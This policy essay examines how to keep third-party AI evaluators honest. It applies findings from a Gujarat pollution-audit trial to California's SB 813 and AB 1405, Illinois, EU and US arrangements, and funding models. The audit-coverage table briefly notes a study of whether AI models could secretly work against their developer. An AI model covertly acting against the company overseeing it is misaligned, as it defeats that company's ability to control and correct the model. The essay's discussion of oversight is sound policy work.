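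Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, since the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

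The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the sample was too small to test each one separately and Duflo and colleagues tested them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the jump may partly reflect something else that changed then. The changes also reinforce each other, so a government that copied only the cheapest one could not count on the same result. A flat fee does little if a factory can add a bribe and nobody repeats the readings, and repeat readings do less if factories can still choose the auditor with the most lenient reputation.

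### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that hopes to be rehired has the same reason to be lenient as a factory's auditor. Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has this problem. In every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor. They caution that their results come from one reform in one state.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Far fewer organisations can test the most capable AI models, and for some dangers there may be only one. Random assignment can still work with small numbers. If three evaluators are qualified and free of conflicts, each has a one-in-three chance of getting the next job, however harsh its last report was. If only one qualifies, random assignment is pointless, but someone other than the developer could still set its fee and recheck its work. Evaluators also need time to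 learn a developer's systems. Where such learning is expensive, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

Duflo and colleagues accept that a small market encourages honesty, because each firm has a valuable reputation to lose. But they note that in the United States even very concentrated markets have not kept reports reliable without a regulator.

Rechecking is easier for AI in one respect. The smoke an auditor measured is gone by the time anyone returns, but a second team can run the same questions on exactly the same version of a model if the developer keeps it available. Red-teaming is harder to recheck. If a red team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may have searched badly, and a second team using other methods could honestly reach a different answer. Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that could help, in which the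 overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An overseer could give the evaluator a model with a known weakness hidden in it. Any bonus would have to depend on false alarms as well as missed faults, or it would reward harshness.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat had numerical limits and a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Few AI dangers have an agreed limit, and a developer that receives an accurate and alarming report can often release the model anyway.

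### SB 813: a state designation that nobody has to use

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", a title for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and criteria.

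Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, tools and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make the payment, or its amount, depend on the results. Apollo Research's voluntary rule is the same. Under both rules, an evaluator still has a reason to please the company, because it can hope for repeat business. In Gujarat, the market rate was also too low to pay for honest work.

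The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an evaluator's designation. These must take account of failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts that impair independence, inadequate documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. An evaluator that left its test machines connected to the internet, as Irregular did, could lose its designation for the cybersecurity lapse even if its reports were honest.

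Each organisation must also report each year to the agency and the state legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. It may remove trade secrets and security details from these reports, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full versions for five years.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit, and those that do gain little legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill would have created a presumption that a developer certified by a private body was not liable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of the companion bill. That would have given developers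 equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier.

### AB 1405: a compulsory register for a narrow kind of work

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency has until that day to open the registry, so auditors may have little time to register before the ban begins.

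An auditor registers by giving its name and contact details, the laws under which it does audits, its certifications, a description of its services and its standard operating procedure. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Unlike a licence, registration requires no test of the auditor's competence.

AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. After each audit, they must give the client a signed report that covers the scope, the results, possible remedies, and any gaps in the evidence or access they received. They must keep the supporting records for ten years. The public would benefit from knowing about gaps in access, because a developer can easily make a model look safe by withholding records. But the client is the only required recipient of the report, and no one has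 to publish it.

The independence rules resemble those of the accounting profession:

- An auditor may not do an audit if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard that it designed for the client.
- A person working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in it.
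- An auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had a material role in the subject of the audit.
- The audit team must collectively have the skills that the audit needs.

The agency can add standards. Accountants licensed in California count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates.

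Under AB 1405, anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep each report until ten years after the auditor's registration ends, and must share it with other state agencies when enforcement requires. It may investigate, remove an auditor that has broken the rules, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The bill sets no fines of its own. Removal would be a severe penalty for a firm that depends on covered audits, but not for a consultancy that does two a year.

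The whistleblower clause is also narrow. An auditor may not prevent, including through employment terms, or punish an employee's report to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency's new complaints website, if the employee reasonably believes the auditor is breaking this law. The clause doesn't cover a danger that the employee discovers at the developer. Industry groups quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee called the clause unnecessary, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and California's general whistleblower law already protect employees, and warned that overlapping rules could confuse them. The rules do overlap, and the clause adds fairly little. Its most useful addition is explicit protection for people who use the new website.

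### From a 12-month ban to a ban on job talks

The version of AB 1405 that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025 barred auditors from accepting employment with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The committee said the bans were meant "to prevent possible collusion".

Legislators later replaced the ban on accepting a job with the rule against discussing jobs during the audit. They kept the ban on recent employees but limited it to people whose old job involved the subject of the audit, so a former receptionist at the developer, for example, can now join the audit team immediately. The final wording also makes clear that both rules apply to individuals. This was uncertain in the early version, which applied them to "an AI auditor", a term that includes companies.

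Suppose a tester finishes an audit on Friday and applies for a job with the developer on Monday. The early version of the law would have barred her from the job for a year. The enacted version lets her take it, as long as she did nothing to seek it before the audit ended. She may have written a lenient report because she was already planning to apply, and nobody could prove it. But a year's wait would have discouraged skilled people from auditing the few companies where they might later want to work.

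### Which tests count as a covered AI audit?

A covered AI audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". A test of what a model can do is usually not a covered audit. The table gives a plain reading of the definition, which the agency could still clarify through regulations.

| Work | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a developer followed the safety framework it published under SB 53 | Probably | SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks |
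| Checking whether a developer's anonymous reporting channel works | Probably | SB 53 requires the channel |
| Irregular's hacking tests | Probably not | They measure a model's abilities, not the developer's compliance |
| Apollo's study of whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company | Probably not | It examines the models' behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards for its own use |
| The dietitian's ratings of the cooking assistant | No | She tests a product and assesses no legal controls |
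| Tests by a developer's own staff | Probably not | An AI auditor assesses a system on behalf of a third party |

The 2025 version was narrower still, because it covered only audits that a state law required. As of July 2026, no California law required an independent audit of an AI system, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The enacted definition also covers an audit that a developer commissions voluntarily, if it examines controls that the law requires. Even so, a firm that does only red-teaming could probably ignore the registry.

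AB 1405 binds individuals only in part. A freelancer who sells covered audits under her own name must register and follow all the rules. An employee of a registered firm does not register, so although the ban on negotiating jobs applies to her, only the firm has a registration to lose. If she falsified a report and moved to another firm, her new employer would find no entry about it in the registry. An accountant who falsified a report could lose a personal licence.

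### Illinois, the White House and the EU

Illinois legislators went further than California by passing SB 315, which would require developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law. The developer would still choose the auditor, who would get all the material reasonably necessary for the job. The audit report would list everyone involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe any material departures from the rules and carry the lead auditor's signature. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency could read the report, and the public would get a summary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature on 1 July 2026. He had signalled that he would sign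 it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves more to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the external evaluator, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This could help an evaluator whose findings would delay a launch, because the managers responsible for the launch could not simply ignore the report. But each company picks its own evaluator. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, though the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. It is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'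 Safety Accord*), so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. They don't need outsiders if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early enough and find nobody suitable. The developer chooses and pays the evaluator.

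Article 92 of the AI Act, which is binding, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the Commission lacks the information to judge whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating a serious risk. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and they must be independent of all AI providers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of all these arrangements, Article 92 comes closest to the Gujarat trial, because a public authority picks the evaluator. However, it covers only particular investigations and does not assign an evaluator to every new model.

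### Relying on contracts

Contracts are the only one of four possible models that evaluators and developers can adopt without waiting for anyone else. A contract can cover work that AB 1405 omits, such as a hacking test in Tel Aviv or a week of red-teaming by a freelancer. For each job, it can fix the fee in advance, protect the evaluator's right to publish and specify who stops a test that goes wrong.

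Anthropic proposed several such terms in June 2026 in a framework for regulating advanced AI, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. Evaluators would see the unredacted version of the developer's risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review that addresses whether they disagree with the report's main claims. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including criticism of how the developer treated them. Anthropic wants the law to require these reviews, but any developer could offer the same terms now.

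Only the parties can enforce a contract, and both may prefer not to. If a developer delays publication for six months, the evaluator can sue, but it would probably lose the client and perhaps others who heard about it. Users of the model have no right to sue under the contract and may not know that the publication clause exists. Even if most evaluators insist on the right to publish, a developer can hire one that does not.

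### A voluntary professional body

Professionals can correct a bad testing standard in months, while a legislature may take years. A professional body could also discipline individuals, which California's registry mostly does not do. Its decisions could still apply when a member moved to another firm or country. It could start from AEF-1, the evaluators' common standard. If the main developers promised to hire only members, expulsion would be a serious penalty.

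Without that promise, an evaluator that dislikes the rules can leave and keep its clients. Members of a small profession may also hesitate to punish someone who might review their own work next year. American accountants had overseen themselves for decades before the Enron scandal. Congress then put the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The accounting profession still had a body that understood the work, but it no longer made the final decisions on discipline. Duflo and colleagues note that legislators left out a rule requiring companies to change auditors periodically, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it.

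### Registration or a licence

A state can regulate evaluators who would never join a professional body. Victims and former employees can use a public register to find out where to complain, and a licence also requires evaluators to prove their competence before they start. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, with a licensing system of this kind. A federal centre would license verification organisations, set rules on their conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year.

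Anthropic's framework also suggests exploring licences. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay the same month, comparing advanced models to aircraft and arguing that the government should be able to block a release if outside tests showed the model was dangerous. Anthropic would have to obey such rules itself, which makes its support more credible, but it could also afford to comply more easily than a new competitor.

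Businesses object that registration is premature. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, argued in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and the resources to do the work. The lack of conduct rules is a reason to write some, as AB 1405 does. The lack of testing standards is a better argument for waiting. A state cannot fairly examine evaluators on methods that experts still dispute, and a licence based on weak methods could make a dangerous model look safe. California partly avoided this problem by delaying registration until 2029 and requiring auditors to follow standards only where suitable ones exist.

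The California Chamber of Commerce made a related complaint about an earlier version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI in every industry. It argued that no seven people could have enough expertise. The enacted law drops the commission and relies on the agency and its working groups. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the same earlier version because Ohio and Connecticut were considering different schemes, so developers might face incompatible requirements. A federal licence would solve this problem, but Congress would have to agree on one.

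In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal that could help with the shortage of standards. They want outside auditors to have deep access to confidential information so that they can check developers' claims about safety and security. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Readers would learn more from a register that listed the level of each audit than from the word "audited". But the levels describe how thorough an audit was, and experts would still have to agree on how much danger is acceptable.

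Registration can also keep newcomers out. Suppose the fee, legal advice and ten years of record-keeping cost each auditor $50,000 a year. That would be 1 per cent of income for a firm earning $5 million and 20 per cent for a two-person team earning $250,000. AB 1405 caps the fee at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not cap the other costs. Large accounting firms would have a further advantage because they already follow professional rules that satisfy the law. If small specialists gave up, developers would depend more on big consultancies, which often sell them other services. A state could base the fee on income, or offer a provisional licence for a single type of test.

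Gujarat's old system gives a more serious reason to doubt licensing. The state certified its auditors and threatened to strike them off, but they still falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. Their clients chose and paid them, and nobody routinely repeated the measurements. California's two laws change none of these three conditions. California's registered auditors may prove more honest than Gujarat's, but registration alone gives them little reason to be.

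### A fund that assigns evaluators

A pooled fund has the best supporting evidence because it could copy most of the Gujarat package. Developers would pay into the fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training. The fund would set a fee that covers the full cost of a thorough test, draw an evaluator at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and pay another team to repeat part of the work. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient report with the next contract. Anthropic's framework includes pooled or government funding among its suggestions. The AI Assessment Fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would not have to assign evaluators at random.

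Developers would object most to giving an evaluator they didn't choose access to an unreleased model. They now choose evaluators partly for their security, and a leak of a model's internal design could harm a developer far more than an unfavorable report. The fund could set security requirements for every evaluator on its list and let a developer reject one evaluator per test for a stated reason. It should record these objections, because a developer that rejected the toughest evaluator every time would be choosing its own evaluator again.

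The fund's managers would also gain the power that developers lose. An evaluator might try to please the fund's director as it now tries to please a client, and a director who came from one developer might send the harshest teams to that developer's rivals. A public draw and a published list of qualified evaluators would make favouritism harder. The repeat checks would also need oversight. Duflo and colleagues measured their reform for only two years and warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

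If payments are voluntary, the remaining weakness is that a developer can stop contributing after a harsh report. This gives the fund a reason to please its largest contributors. A legal duty to pay would solve this, but neither of California's laws creates one.
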